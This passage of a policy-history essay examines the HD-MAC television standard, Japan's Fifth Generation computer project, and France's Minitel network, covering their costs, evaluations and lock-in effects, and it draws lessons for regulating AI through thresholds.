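Companies also spent money outside Eureka. Dermot Nolan, a consultant whom Homer quotes, estimated that European companies had invested about £2 billion in high-definition television (roughly 2.5 billion ecu at the exchange rate in Homer's article). This presumably includes their share of Eureka 95. The 5 billion figure is harder to explain because European Voice does not specify who spent it. It may be a worldwide total, since the preceding sentence is about European, Japanese and American manufacturers.

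HD-MAC probably cost European taxpayers hundreds of millions of ecu and companies considerably more. The 850 million ecu that Britain vetoed was never spent.

### Japan's system and the American contest

Japan's system, MUSE, was also a hybrid. NHK's engineers compressed the high-definition picture digitally and transmitted it as an analog signal by satellite. NHK began daily one-hour broadcasts in June 1989, years before Europe planned to start, but Sony's first receiver cost about $33,000 in 1990. By 1993 the cheapest full-quality sets cost nearly $10,000, and manufacturers sold only 15,000 that year.

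The United States had no system of its own to defend. In 1987 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, appointed an advisory committee to compare proposals from companies and laboratories. The number of proposals peaked at 21, and HDTV Magazine (2005) describes how reviewers eliminated most of them. By 1990 the FCC had decided that a high-definition broadcast must fit into an existing 6-megahertz television channel, and that stations would send it alongside their ordinary broadcasts. This requirement was closer to a performance standard than a design standard, because it let engineers choose how to fit the picture into the channel.

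On June 1, 1990, General Instrument, an American maker of satellite and cable equipment, proposed an all-digital system. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 dots, sent 30 times a second with 16 bits for each dot, takes about a billion bits a second. But the system the Americans eventually developed had to fit into about 20 million, so compression had to remove 98 percent of the data. This was possible because neighboring dots are usually similar and most of a picture barely changes from one moment to the next.

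Rivals quickly changed their plans. *Digital television and HDTV in America* (Flaherty, 1994), by a CBS executive who helped run the contest, reports that only five high-definition systems remained by 1991, four of them fully digital. The committee dropped the fifth, a version of MUSE, in February 1993 after the digital systems performed significantly better in tests. None of the digital systems was good enough to win outright, so in May their developers combined them into one, under the name "Grand Alliance".

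The Americans were partly lucky. Many people had expected the winner to add a second signal to the existing analog one, a gradual approach like Europe's. In the month of General Instrument's proposal, the Office of Technology Assessment described American manufacturers as "running a distant third in a three-way race." The contest was also slow, and by 1994 the FCC expected to choose a standard about two and a half years later than planned. It had kept part of the broadcasting spectrum frozen while testing continued. But the FCC's rules allowed a late entrant to win, and no American law required viewers or manufacturers to buy equipment for an earlier favorite.

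### What European officials could have known

The first directive was a reasonable choice of technology in 1986. European officials had no digital competitor to consider, the Japanese system they wanted to keep out was a hybrid like theirs, and MAC improved on PAL.

The directive's scope rule is harder to excuse, because officials could have asked whether households would be able to receive signals from a medium-power satellite. Investors had proposed one for Luxembourg in 1983, and SES had taken over their satellite contract by the time the Council adopted the directive. Kleinsteuber cites a 1987 warning that regulators would have trouble controlling the project, and says they ignored the warning.

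By the end of 1990, they had reason to doubt the technology as well. Philips and Thomson, which led Eureka 95, were also competing in the American contest, as Tech Monitor reported at the time, so they were well placed to track General Instrument's proposal for a digital system. Canceling HD-MAC because of a proposal would have been rash, but waiting would have done little harm. Full HD-MAC broadcasts were not due until 1994, and another year was likely to show whether the digital system worked. General Instrument announced in 1991 that it had built one.

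The May 1992 decision is the hardest to defend. By then, engineers had finished laboratory tests on three of the five American systems, and the Commission had changed its own draft to exempt digital broadcasting. The ministers therefore had good reason to think HD-MAC's digital rival was close. According to a French parliamentary study from the same year, summarized in EPTA's *High definition digital television*, the future was certain to be fully digital and only the date was uncertain. The study also found that D2-MAC was not spreading fast enough to serve as a transitional standard.

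The same study still supported subsidies for D2-MAC, partly to earn a return on money already invested. The 1992 directive's preamble likewise mentions "significant investments involving many jobs". Neither is a good reason to require a standard. Governments and companies could not recover what they had spent by asking viewers to buy decoders for a system with a short future. A better argument was that D2-MAC was ready, and according to the study it was the only available way to broadcast in widescreen, while nobody knew how many years digital television would take.

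### The case for HD-MAC's supporters

Eureka 95 succeeded as engineering. *The Digital Television Maze*, a memoir by Leonardo Chiariglione, founder of the group that developed MPEG-2, describes how the project produced a full range of equipment, from studio cameras to receivers, which broadcasters used to cover the 1992 Winter Olympics. Philips and Thomson then became leading participants in the American digital project, and Thomson won the contract to supply decoders for DirecTV, a digital satellite service with 150 channels.

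Their engineers probably used some of what they had learned from HD-MAC, since it also involved digital picture processing. But Thomson had recently bought the television business of RCA, an American pioneer in the field, so its success in America may owe more to that purchase than to Eureka. The European Policy Forum also argued that HD-MAC had kept companies from researching more competitive products. A Scandinavian group developed its own digital high-definition system for just 6 million marks, which suggests that Europe could have explored digital television without giving up MAC.

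A stronger point in Europe's favor is that it changed course quickly, giving up HD-MAC in 1993 while Japan kept MUSE for years longer. In February 1994 Akimasa Egawa, the Japanese official in charge of broadcasting, said publicly that MUSE was becoming obsolete. He withdrew his proposal to switch after NHK, manufacturers and retailers protested. NHK accepted a rapid move to digital broadcasting only after its top managers changed in 1997.

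Hart attributes Japan's delay to NHK and its allies, who had already invested in satellites, picture tubes and chips for MUSE. Europe had less to lose because it had never started a regular HD-MAC service and hardly anybody owned a set. This was partly because the gap in the 1986 directive let broadcasters stay with PAL, which saved millions of households from buying MAC equipment and prevented the lock-in that the directive might otherwise have caused.

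Digital television was not the only reason HD-MAC failed. D2-MAC, on which the whole plan depended, was already losing to PAL, an older and technically inferior system that cost viewers nothing extra. Expensive sets, faulty satellites and unwilling broadcasters made things worse. One case is not enough to separate the effects of these problems, or to establish whether HD-MAC would have succeeded if digital television had arrived ten years later. It also cannot show how often such mandates fail, since European governments backed GSM, the digital mobile telephone standard, in the same years, and it succeeded.

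## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began an eleven-year project to develop computers that would solve problems by logical reasoning. The industry sorted computers into generations by their parts: vacuum tubes in the first, transistors in the second, integrated circuits in the third and much denser chips in the fourth. MITI wanted a fifth generation that would also work in a new way. The researchers built machines that met their speed target, but manufacturers never turned them into successful products. The project only funded research and, unlike the HD-MAC directives, imposed no duties on anyone.

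### Logic programming and the central hypothesis

In most programming languages, a programmer tells the computer which steps to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here is a three-line example in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language:

```
parent(hana, ken).  parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
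?- grandparent(hana, Who).
```

The first line contains two facts, that Hana is a parent of Ken and that Ken is a parent of Yui. The second line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. The third line is a query for Hana's grandchildren. The computer matches the query to the rule, finds a child of Hana (Ken), finds a child of Ken (Yui), and answers "Yui". Each of these three matches counts as one logical inference. The same program can also find Yui's grandparent, although nobody wrote steps for that.

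MITI and the computer manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. The project's central hypothesis, in ICOT's words, was that "logical inference using knowledgebases" would be the "kernel function" of future computing. A knowledge base is a large store of facts and rules like the ones above, about a subject such as law or medicine.

ICOT combined this with parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The two seemed to fit together well. If Hana had ten children, for example, ten processors could each look up the children of one of them. Special machines would do this very quickly, and engineers would measure their speed in logical inferences per second, or LIPS.

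### The plan and the budget

A committee spent 1979 to 1981 choosing the project's technology, in more than a hundred meetings. It discussed supercomputers, workstations and distributed computers before settling on parallel machines with a logic programming language at their core. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the process by Koichi Furukawa, one of the project's research leaders.

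National prestige was part of the reason. Carl Hewitt, an American critic of logic programming, argues in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI wanted to answer the complaint that Japan copied the United States, and that it chose Prolog partly because most of the work on it was happening outside the United States. The computer scientist Ehud Shapiro had a similar impression when he visited in 1982, writing that the project would "refute accusations that Japan is only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad" (quoted in Shapiro 1992).

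The plan was to build a prototype with about a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). MITI divided the work into three stages. The first, for basic technologies, cost about ¥8 billion, and the second, for small and medium-sized subsystems, about ¥22 billion. The third, for the full prototype, cost about ¥21 billion over three years, and MITI then added a year of evaluation and improvement for ¥3.6 billion. The total was ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). MITI paid for all of it but had to negotiate each year's budget with the Ministry of Finance.

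### From Prolog to parallel machines

ICOT's first machines were single-processor workstations called Personal Sequential Inference machines, or PSI. They ran an extended version of Prolog, and the researchers wrote the operating system in that language too. The researchers programmed on these workstations while they worked out how to build a parallel machine.

Prolog turned out to be a poor fit for parallel work. Suppose Hana has two children, Ken and Mari, and only Mari has a child. To find Hana's grandchild, Prolog checks Ken first, finds nothing, then goes back and checks Mari. This searching and backing up suits one processor but is hard to coordinate across hundreds. Prolog also had no built-in way for programs to run side by side and exchange messages, which an operating system needs.

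The researchers looked at new languages from abroad, including Shapiro's Concurrent Prolog and one by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London. These used "committed choice", in which the computer takes the first rule whose opening condition holds and never goes back to try the others. In 1985 Kazunori Ueda designed a simpler language of this kind, and ICOT built its core language, KL1, on it. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) calls this a "language shift". The shift made parallel programs practical, but programmers lost Prolog's automatic search and had to write searches themselves.

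Looking back on this choice in *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency*, Ueda (2018) describes logic programming as the project's "working hypothesis". He adds that ICOT wanted its parallel machine to be a new form of general-purpose computer, so the language had to express many kinds of parallel algorithm and a complete operating system. A language for pure logic did not have to do either. KL1 was therefore a compromise, and ICOT had changed a central part of the original idea within about three years. It could do this because no outside company or customer yet depended on Prolog machines.

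ICOT and the manufacturers then built five models of Parallel Inference Machine, or PIM. The largest had 512 processors and reached a peak of 156 million LIPS, while another with 256 processors reached 153 million. Both figures exceeded the target of 100 million but were near the bottom of the range the planners had set. The five models had more than a thousand processors only when counted together.

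### What the official evaluation found

In March 1993 an official committee published the project's final evaluation report, *第五世代コンピュータ・プロジェクト 最終評価報告書*. The committee judged the project a success that had opened up a new generation of computers. It said the project's parallel machines were the fastest in the world at logical inference and about a hundred times as fast as a large mainframe.

It also described about twenty experimental applications. A theorem-proving program ran more than 200 times as fast on 256 processors as on one, and it solved some open problems in algebra. Another program compared new criminal cases with statutes and past judgments and suggested which laws might apply. A third simulated electronic circuits and took about three person-months to write, which the committee considered less than a tenth of the usual effort for parallel software.

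The theorem prover's results are good evidence that the machines worked, because it is difficult to speed up an irregular search with hundreds of processors. The evidence about programming effort is weaker, because ICOT's own staff wrote the programs on machines they knew well, and the comparison was with an estimate of what other methods would have required.

The committee acknowledged some of the project's gaps. ICOT never built the systems for understanding speech and images that the original plan had included. It concluded that they would require an enormous store of organized background knowledge, and narrowed its research to language and methods of representing knowledge. The committee also acknowledged that many problems remained before anyone could build full practical systems.

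### The outside assessors

ICOT invited foreign researchers to an evaluation workshop in June 1992. Shapiro described it as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials who attended. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open.

Many of the assessors came from the field they were judging, and some had contributed to the project. Shapiro and Clark had designed languages that influenced KL1. Tick (1992) mentioned in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that he had worked at ICOT for a year on a visitor's grant. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Tärnlund thanked the leaders for making it "such an outstanding success" and recalled several enjoyable workshops with them. Bibel (1992) admitted in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that people might consider his judgment biased.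 He had given an invited lecture at the project's opening conference in 1981, and in 1990 he had encouraged ICOT's planners to emphasize theorem proving, which he later praised as one of the project's achievements.

*Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (Michard, 1992) was one exception, because Michard had no earlier direct contact with ICOT. But he worked in a different field, so he concentrated on how others might use the results. The assessors who best understood the technology generally had the most reason to want it to succeed.

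For this reason, their criticisms are more persuasive than their praise. Shapiro admired KL1's underlying language and its operating system, PIMOS, but thought the applications had shown that the approach was practical, not that it was clearly superior. He reported that most speakers considered the hardware less important in the long run, and that some thought spending so much on it had been a mistake. *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* (Clark, 1992) warned that the achievements would have far less impact than they should unless the work continued in some form.

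Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, who had dealt with ICOT for four years, gave a blunt assessment in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*. He concluded that the systems were not so much easier to use that people would switch to them immediately, and that special hardware did not run knowledge-based systems faster than general-purpose hardware did. But he thought logic programming could probably serve many applications, and he praised Japan as the only country willing to pay to find out.

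Americans with a less direct stake reached a similar conclusion about the products. Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe wrote in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993) that ICOT had met its speed target and built an excellent system for parallel logic programming. But they found that its applications were only demonstrations, and that the manufacturers became disenchanted because customers had no stream of useful programs to run. Both men belonged to an American panel that had visited 19 Japanese sites in March 1992 to research *Knowledge-based systems in Japan* (Feigenbaum, Engelmore and colleagues, 1993). Feigenbaum wasn't entirely detached, since he had co-written a popular book in 1983 about Japan's challenge to the American computer industry.

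### Why other technologies overtook it

Ordinary processors improved quickly. Furukawa estimated that the number of components on a chip quadrupled every three years. If speed rose at the same rate, a special machine that took four years to build would have to be more than six times as fast as the ordinary computers available at the start of the project just to match those on sale when it was finished. Bibel wrote in 1992 that general-purpose machines could advance enough in the meantime to make up for being unspecialized.

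ICOT's own later work shows that the project's special hardware had lost most of its advantage within about a year of the project's end. In 1993 and 1994 its researchers developed KLIC, a system that translated KL1 programs into the common programming language C so that they could run on ordinary computers. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, reports that KLIC reached 3.7 million LIPS on a DEC workstation. The largest parallel machine had averaged about 0.3 million LIPS for each of its 512 processors, so the workstation's processor was about twelve times as fast. On paper, 42 such workstations would equal the whole machine, though in practice it would take more because processors lose time when they have to coordinate.

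The special machines also kept users away. ICOT released its software for free in 1992, but the major programs ran only on its own hardware, which few outsiders had. Programmers would have had to learn an unfamiliar language to write for a machine they could not easily buy, and manufacturers had little reason to sell a machine with so few programs. Increasing returns put a newcomer at the same kind of disadvantage in Arthur's model. By the time KLIC removed the need for special hardware, programmers had many other languages to choose from.

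People have to write down the facts and rules in a knowledge base. ICOT found this harder in law and the social sciences than in the natural sciences, and its decision to narrow its work on speech and images suggests that these needed more effort than it could manage. Much later, AI moved to systems that learn from data, so nobody has to write rules for recognizing a face or a spoken word.

Japanese officials could hardly have chosen neural networks in 1981. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, argued that there was no alternative to logic at the time and that neural networks were "a good seven years away". This may be slightly generous to the officials, because researchers had studied neural networks since the 1950s, but nobody had shown that they could do what ICOT wanted. Treleaven also noticed that MITI's plan for its next computing project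 was almost identical to the old one, with neural networks in place of logic. This time MITI chose the technology that eventually succeeded, but about two decades before it came to dominate AI.

The hypothesis was partly right. Modern AI depends on parallel processing and specialized chips, as ICOT expected, but the chips perform very large numbers of similar arithmetic operations. The evaluation committee had contrasted this regular, numerical parallel processing with the irregular, logical kind that ICOT pursued. Specialized hardware succeeded once many customers wanted to run the same kind of program on it, so the project's failure does not show that such hardware is always a mistake.

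### A failed product and useful research

People disagree about what the project was for, and therefore about whether it failed. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that MITI never intended it to make Japanese industry more competitive. They say the project's aim was basic research for the international community, and that it achieved this aim. Furukawa likewise describes a shift from catching up with foreign industry to contributing to science.

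"Never" is probably too strong. Shapiro's 1982 report described the ultimate goal as integrated systems "suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade". Computer manufacturers jointly owned ICOT and lent it their engineers, and their disenchantment suggests they had expected more than published papers. In *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the economist Thayer Watkins describes the project as an attempt to leapfrog Western computer expertise. The planners seem to have wanted both scientific prestige and an eventual industry, and prestige became more prominent as an industry became less likely.

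The project failed as a source of products. Uchida reports that a high-level committee convened by MITI found the results too far from the market for companies to commercialize within a few years. Bibel put the economic impact in 1992 at "close to zero", although he thought it unfair to expect more from basic research so soon.

The project's research results were better. Japanese computer scientists became much better known abroad, and about 30 researchers moved from the project to major universities between 1991 and 1993. More than 2,100 people had downloaded the free software by late 1994, and dozens of universities used KLIC for teaching. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* credits the project with a significant line of research into concurrent logic languages. A small community still works on these languages, and Shapiro's *GLP* (2026) presents a new one for AI. It is hard to determine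 whether this was worth ¥54 billion, because nobody knows what the same engineers would have done otherwise.

### Programs abroad

The project had a large effect on other governments, starting before ICOT had results. Bibel and Stevens both connect the project with several programs of the 1980s. The main ones were MCC, a research consortium of American companies, Britain's Alvey program and the European Community's ESPRIT program. They also name ECRC, a Munich laboratory founded by European computer manufacturers, and SICS, a Swedish research institute.

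Bibel called these programs a "direct consequence" of the Japanese project. Stevens wrote that Japan seemed to have taken a lead that the West could not quickly answer, and that this had pushed governments to act. He thought the project had even influenced the later American program for high-performance computing. Both were sympathetic to ICOT and had reason to overstate its influence. European governments were already worried about their computer industries, so they would probably have spent some of this money anyway. But the timing supports Bibel and Stevens, and people at the time commonly described the new programs as a response to Japan.

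Not all the foreign programs adopted Japan's technology. Treleaven thought the project's wider influence was on how governments organized collaborative research, with companies, universities and officials working to a shared plan. But Japan's announcement had led other governments to commit money before anyone could know whether the original idea worked. This matters for the theory that favors dividing early trials between technologies, because governments that copy one another may run fewer independent trials than there are programs.

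### Lessons for regulation

The project was easy to end. Uchida gives these figures for its last two years and the follow-on project that adapted the software to ordinary computers:

| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Staff at ICOT | Staff at subcontracted companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 7.2 | 90 | 500 |
| 1992 | 3.6 | 60 | 200 |
| 1993 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |
| 1994 | 1.3 | 40 | 50 |

ICOT planned to close its research center in March 1995, and the engineers returned to their companies. The 1992 HD-MAC directive, by contrast, remained in force after the policy behind it ended, because a law does not lapse when funding stops. The Fifth Generation project therefore provides little evidence of how much harm an outdated rule does or how hard it is to change.

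The Fifth Generation project shows how hard it can be to find neutral reviewers for a technical commitment. MITI needed people who understood parallel logic programming, but few people who did were neutral about its future. Regulators who review a compute threshold may face the same difficulty, since much of the relevant expertise belongs to companies that the threshold affects. They can reduce the problem by asking assessors, before the results are in, what they would count as failure.

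MITI wanted useful intelligent machines, and the speed target, set in LIPS, was a proxy that engineers could measure. The machines passed the target while that goal remained distant, because fast inference is valuable only if people can express their problems as facts and rules.

If a legislature in 1985 had asked leading experts for a threshold for regulating powerful AI, it might reasonably have chosen 100 million LIPS. That law would have covered ICOT's harmless parallel machines and missed today's language models, which do not work by matching queries to written rules. Nobody proposed such a law, and training compute is a broader measure than LIPS. Early drafts of the EU AI Act were broader still in one respect, because they listed logic-based methods as AI alongside machine learning. But even well-informed experts in 1985 would have chosen a number tied to the approach they knew best.

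## France's Minitel network

In the early 1980s, while ICOT's researchers were building machines that few outsiders could use, France's telephone administration began lending households a free terminal called the Minitel. It had a small screen and keyboard, and connected through the telephone line to a national directory, banks, shops and chat rooms. The whole system was officially called Teletel, but people called that Minitel too. It grew until about 1993, then lost ground to the web, and closed on June 30, 2012.

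La Dépêche de Nouvelle-Calédonie's *Comment la France a créé Internet avant les Américains* (2026) calls Minitel one of France's greatest technological successes of the twentieth century. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, people in Silicon Valley who lived through the period tend to regard the network as an example of how not to run an online system.

### What the state wanted

In the late 1960s France had 13 telephones per 100 people, compared with 21 in Britain and nearly 50 in the United States and Sweden. The state telephone administration, the Direction générale des télécommunications (DGT), then ran an expensive program that installed millions of lines and replaced old exchanges with digital ones, according to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*, a history of early online services.

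British engineers had meanwhile developed videotex, which sends pages of text and simple pictures over a telephone line to a screen and lets the user reply. In 1977 the DGT's director, Gérard Théry, told his staff to turn French laboratory prototypes into a product, partly because he didn't want France to end up with a British standard. A year later Simon Nora and Alain Minc made videotex part of a national strategy, arguing in a report to President Giscard d'Estaing that France could escape its dependence on American computer companies by combining computers with telephones.

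The DGT also hoped to stop printing telephone directories, because subscribers with a terminal could look up numbers on the screen. According to the OECD's *France's Experience with the Minitel* (1998), the system was also supposed to make the whole population familiar with computers, earn a profit, produce exports and be easy to upgrade. The DGT tested it with 55 residents of Saint-Malo in 1980 and began offering it to the public in 1982.

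### One session and its bill

The basic Minitel had a black-and-white screen that showed 24 rows of 40 characters and built pictures out of small blocks. It could not run programs, and all the information came from computers elsewhere, most of which belonged to private companies. Each terminal cost the DGT about 1,000 francs, or $140, at the end of 1985, according to *The Teletel/Minitel System in France* (Hart, 1988).

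According to the Revue française des télécommunications (1986), a person reserving a train seat by Minitel in early 1986 first dialed a number beginning with 3615 on an ordinary telephone. A gateway in the telephone network answered with a high-pitched tone. The caller then pressed a key on the Minitel, which took over the line, and the gateway sent a welcome page. When the caller typed "SNCF", the name of the national railway, the gateway connected the caller to the railway's computer through Transpac, a public data network that had opened in 1978.

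Transpac divided data into labeled packets so that many users could share a line. A Transpac connection could carry 90 times as many videotex sessions as a telephone channel, so distance added little to the cost and the DGT charged the same price across the country. A message crossed France in about a tenth of a second. The telephone line to the terminal was the slow part, at 1,200 bits a second. At ten bits for each character, a full page took eight seconds to appear.

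The DGT charged the woman 0.77 francs for every 45 seconds, so after 15 minutes she owed 15.40 francs. It added this to her telephone bill without naming the railway, then passed five-eighths of the money (9.63 francs) to the railway and kept 5.77 francs. She did not need an account or a password, and if she never paid her bill, the DGT took the loss. The DGT called this payment system Kiosque, after the newsstands where people buy papers from many publishers.

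Minitel's prices varied with the number dialed. A bank might use 3614, where customers paid 0.77 francs every two minutes and the bank received none of it. By 1997 some professional databases cost more than 500 francs an hour.

### How private services got started

Households would not have wanted terminals without services, and companies would not have built services without users. The DGT solved this problem by providing the directory as the first service and lending the terminals for free. It could afford this because it had a monopoly and could subsidize Minitel with income from telephone calls.

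Companies then found it easy to join. They could use any computer that produced pages in the standard format, and they never had to send a bill. The OECD put the minimum cost of starting a service at 100,000 francs, about the price of a hundred terminals. Sutherland (1991), in *Minitel*, thought the Kiosque tariff did more than any other feature to create new services.

The state still had to approve each provider. Newspaper publishers feared the competition, and at first their lobbying largely reserved Kiosque for the press. According to IEEE Spectrum, entrepreneurs got around this by printing sham newspapers or buying access from someone who had it. The DGT usually let them in and took its share. So many people used the system that in June 1985 Transpac's switches overloaded and the network failed.

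| Year | Terminals (millions) | Services | Hours of use, without the directory (millions) | Operator's Kiosque revenue (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0.12 | 142 | – | – |
| 1987 | 3.37 | 7,196 | 52 | – |
| 1991 | 6.00 | 17,297 | 83 | 2.2 |
| 1993 | 6.49 | 23,227 | 90 | 3.0 |
| 1995 | 6.40 | 25,100 | 84 | 3.1 |
| 1997 | 6.15 | 25,201 | 83 | 2.9 |

These are OECD figures, except for the number of services in 1983, which is from *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3*. In the 1990s people spent another 22 or 23 million hours a year on the directory.

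Sex chat lines produced much of the early growth. Their owners hired people, often young men posing as women, to keep customers talking while the charges added up. The lines accounted for nearly half of consumer use in 1987. By 1992 their share of consumer time, excluding the directory, had fallen to 27 percent, and banking, travel, shopping and news made up much of the rest.

### Why Britain's Prestel stayed small

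Britain started earlier but achieved much less. Its Post Office ran a videotex service called Prestel, which displayed pages on a television. Customers had to pay for a suitable set or an adapter, and the Post Office kept all the pages on its own computers. Prestel never reached 100,000 subscribers. Hart blamed high entry costs for users and providers. According to the DGT's journal, the British had helped companies set up services but neglected the people who would use them.

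Free terminals were probably the main difference. Feenberg points out in *From Information to Communication* that Teletel used no technology that other countries lacked, so better engineering cannot explain its success. France Télécom, as the DGT became in 1988, later tried to sell the system abroad without giving away terminals, with poor results. But most of the services were in French, which would have put off foreign customers anyway. Prestel also tied up the family television and lacked Teletel's thousands of independent computers, so comparing the two systems can't show how well free terminals would have worked alone.

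Prestel's failure had one advantage for Britain. When the web arrived, hardly any British companies had a profitable videotex business to protect.

### Whether France got its money back

France's national audit court examined the program in 1989, and a Sénat report from the same year summarizes the court's findings. By the end of 1987, the administration had spent 8.3 billion francs, not counting early research or aid to the press. Savings and income came to 2.9 billion, leaving a gap of 5.4 billion. The court called the program's profitability "uncertain". Paul Quilès, the minister responsible, replied that the court had left out Transpac's profits and that such a large project needed more time.

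The ministry's own accounts, which the Sénat published in a budget report that year, included Transpac and put the deficit for 1984 to 1987 at 4.1 billion francs. They showed a first annual surplus, of 383 million, for 1989. That surplus included 327 million from Transpac and 249 million saved on printed directories and telephone inquiries. Both were real benefits of Minitel, but without them Minitel would have lost 193 million.

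Estimates for the program's whole life are less certain. Lemaire, in *Le Minitel*, puts the total investment at about 20 billion francs, including 7 billion for terminals, and reports that France Télécom said it recovered the money in ten years. *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* calls it doubtful that Minitel made an overall profit before the later 1990s, if it ever did. Quilès credited the system with adding about 5 billion francs to the economy in 1988, but he included the extra sales of companies that made the equipment, much of which the state had bought.

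The industrial strategy mostly failed. French manufacturers made the terminals, but many providers bought American computers to run their services because the French company Bull did not offer the software they wanted. Exports were tiny. Even the higher of the OECD's two figures for foreign use in 1994, about 1.4 million hours, was less than 2 percent of use in France.

### Who could not leave

Kiosque rewarded slow services. If the railway had redesigned its pages so that a three-minute search took 90 seconds, its income from that search would have fallen from 1.93 francs to 0.96. France Télécom's share would also have halved. The OECD concluded that the payment system that had launched Minitel had become the main obstacle to its growth. But providers could not keep customers connected indefinitely. The average call fell from 5.5 minutes in 1990 to 4.3 in 1997, and in a 1994 survey 91 percent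 of respondents said Minitel needed lower prices.

The display was also hard to change. Later terminals offered color and memory, but a company that wanted to reach every user had to design for the oldest model. Replacing six million terminals at 1,000 francs each would have cost 6 billion francs. The OECD blamed this stagnation on proprietary standards, although its own comparison table lists Minitel as non-proprietary, and France Télécom published the specifications for free. The OECD also gave a more convincing explanation, which is that only France Télécom could decide when to upgrade Minitel, while many people and companies could improve the Internet.

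Even the network's structure was tied to the payment system. Providers' computers could not connect directly to one another, because all traffic had to pass through the part of the network that measured it. In 1978, the government had chosen to support Transpac over Cyclades, a French research network. Transpac set up a path between two computers before they exchanged data, while Cyclades let each packet travel independently. Louis Pouzin, the head of Cyclades, took his ideas to the American team whose network became the Internet, according to Paloque-Berges.

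Ordinary users were not locked in, since they had paid nothing for the terminal and could stop using it whenever they liked. They could also buy a computer and keep using Minitel services through an adapter board. The number of these boards rose from 390,000 in 1993 to an estimated 1.3 million in 1996. France Télécom and the service providers had much more to lose. Louis Roncin, who led the providers' trade association, said in 1997 that most providers wanted to preserve the network, especially its payment system.

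### Did Minitel delay the Internet in France?

In a speech at Hourtin in August 1997, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin said France had fallen behind, warned that Minitel could hold back newer technology, and asked France Télécom to help move services to the Internet. The OECD study largely supported his view.

Some of the best evidence concerns public services. In *From far away to a click away*, the historian Valérie Schafer quotes an account of a researcher who put railway timetables on the web in the mid-1990s. The railway, which was earning money from its 3615 Minitel service, pressed the researcher's institution to shut the site down. In 1995 the civil servant Christian Scherer had to remove extracts of the official gazette from his website. A private company held the right to republish the gazette and was about to start a paid Minitel service.

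The state also took advice from people with a stake in the old system. In 1994 it asked Théry, who had launched Minitel, to report on "information highways". He wrote that the Internet was insecure, had no way to bill for services and earned only a twelfth of Minitel's revenue. Those criticisms were mostly fair in 1994, but he was judging the Internet by what Minitel did well. France Télécom did not decide to offer Internet services until 1996, according to *A Cultural Battle* (Dauncey 1997).

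It is harder to show that Minitel kept households offline. France was certainly behind, as these figures from Dauncey and the OECD indicate:

| 1995 | Homes with a computer | Computers on the Internet, without universities and businesses | The same, per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 14.3% | 110,000 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 25.0% | 340,000 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 20.8% | 390,000 | 6.7 |

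Germany had about 2.2 times as many connected computers per person as France and 1.7 times the share of homes with a computer, so computer ownership explains most of that gap. It explains much less of the gap with Britain, which had 3.5 times as many connected computers per person but only 1.5 times the share of homes with a computer. Language is a likely reason, since about 70 percent of Internet servers were still in English in 1997.

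However, Minitel may have reduced computer ownership, because a household with a free terminal had less reason to buy a computer. In 1990, 11 percent of French homes and 15 percent of American homes had a computer. By 1995, the figures were 14.3 percent in France and 25.5 percent in the United States. But Italy and Spain, which had not handed out millions of terminals, had even lower figures than France that year.

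Telephone prices also discouraged people from using the Internet. Connecting cost about 15 francs an hour in France in 1997, on top of a monthly subscription. Americans generally paid a flat rate for local calls, which made long sessions cheap. British and German households also paid by the minute, though, so this can't be the main reason France was behind those countries.

For many households, Minitel was cheaper than a computer with Internet access. Minitel users spent about 6.3 billion francs in 1996, or roughly 1,000 francs for each terminal, including those in offices. A basic computer and modem cost at least 6,000 francs, and an Internet subscription cost at least 660 francs a year. A family that checked train times and its bank balance had little reason to spend that much, regardless of what the railway and France Télécom did to protect their income.

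The audit court had already noticed a similar effect in 1989. The state was also building cable networks, originally planned as interactive fiber-optic systems. The court thought that if the state had kept to that plan, Minitel would have drawn away many of the networks' potential customers, although the same budget had paid for both. The court hadn't measured this effect, but its judgment shows that officials had reason to expect the problem before the web existed.

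Minitel also prepared people for the web. In 1994, 1.2 million French households bought something through it, while only 800,000 American households bought anything over the Internet. In *Minitel*, Brian Carpenter (2024) recalls that his group at CERN, the laboratory where the web began, looked seriously at the French system. They rejected it because it depended on videotex and a monopoly carrier, but they saw from it many things the public might do with the web.

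Home Internet access in France grew slowly at first, then quickly. According to Médiamétrie's *A look back over 20 years of digital technology and the Internet*, fewer than 1 percent of households had it in autumn 1997, 4.7 percent in 1999 and 27.4 percent in 2003. (The OECD gives 7.5 percent for 1996, which doesn't fit its own count of 500,000 French users.) The government went online faster, and by 2000 it had about 600 websites, which the consulting firm Andersen ranked first in Europe for range and quality.

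Minitel probably delayed the move to the Internet by two or three years for some French companies and public bodies, because they had Minitel income to protect. Its effect on households was probably smaller, and these figures are not enough to separate that effect from those of expensive computers and a mostly English-language Internet.

### Obsolete, but hardly premature

Minitel's display was obsolete by the mid-1990s. Olivier Crépin-Leblond (2024) recalls in *Minitel* that videotex was an asset at first, because it provided simple graphics at low cost, but became a handicap once the web could show much more.

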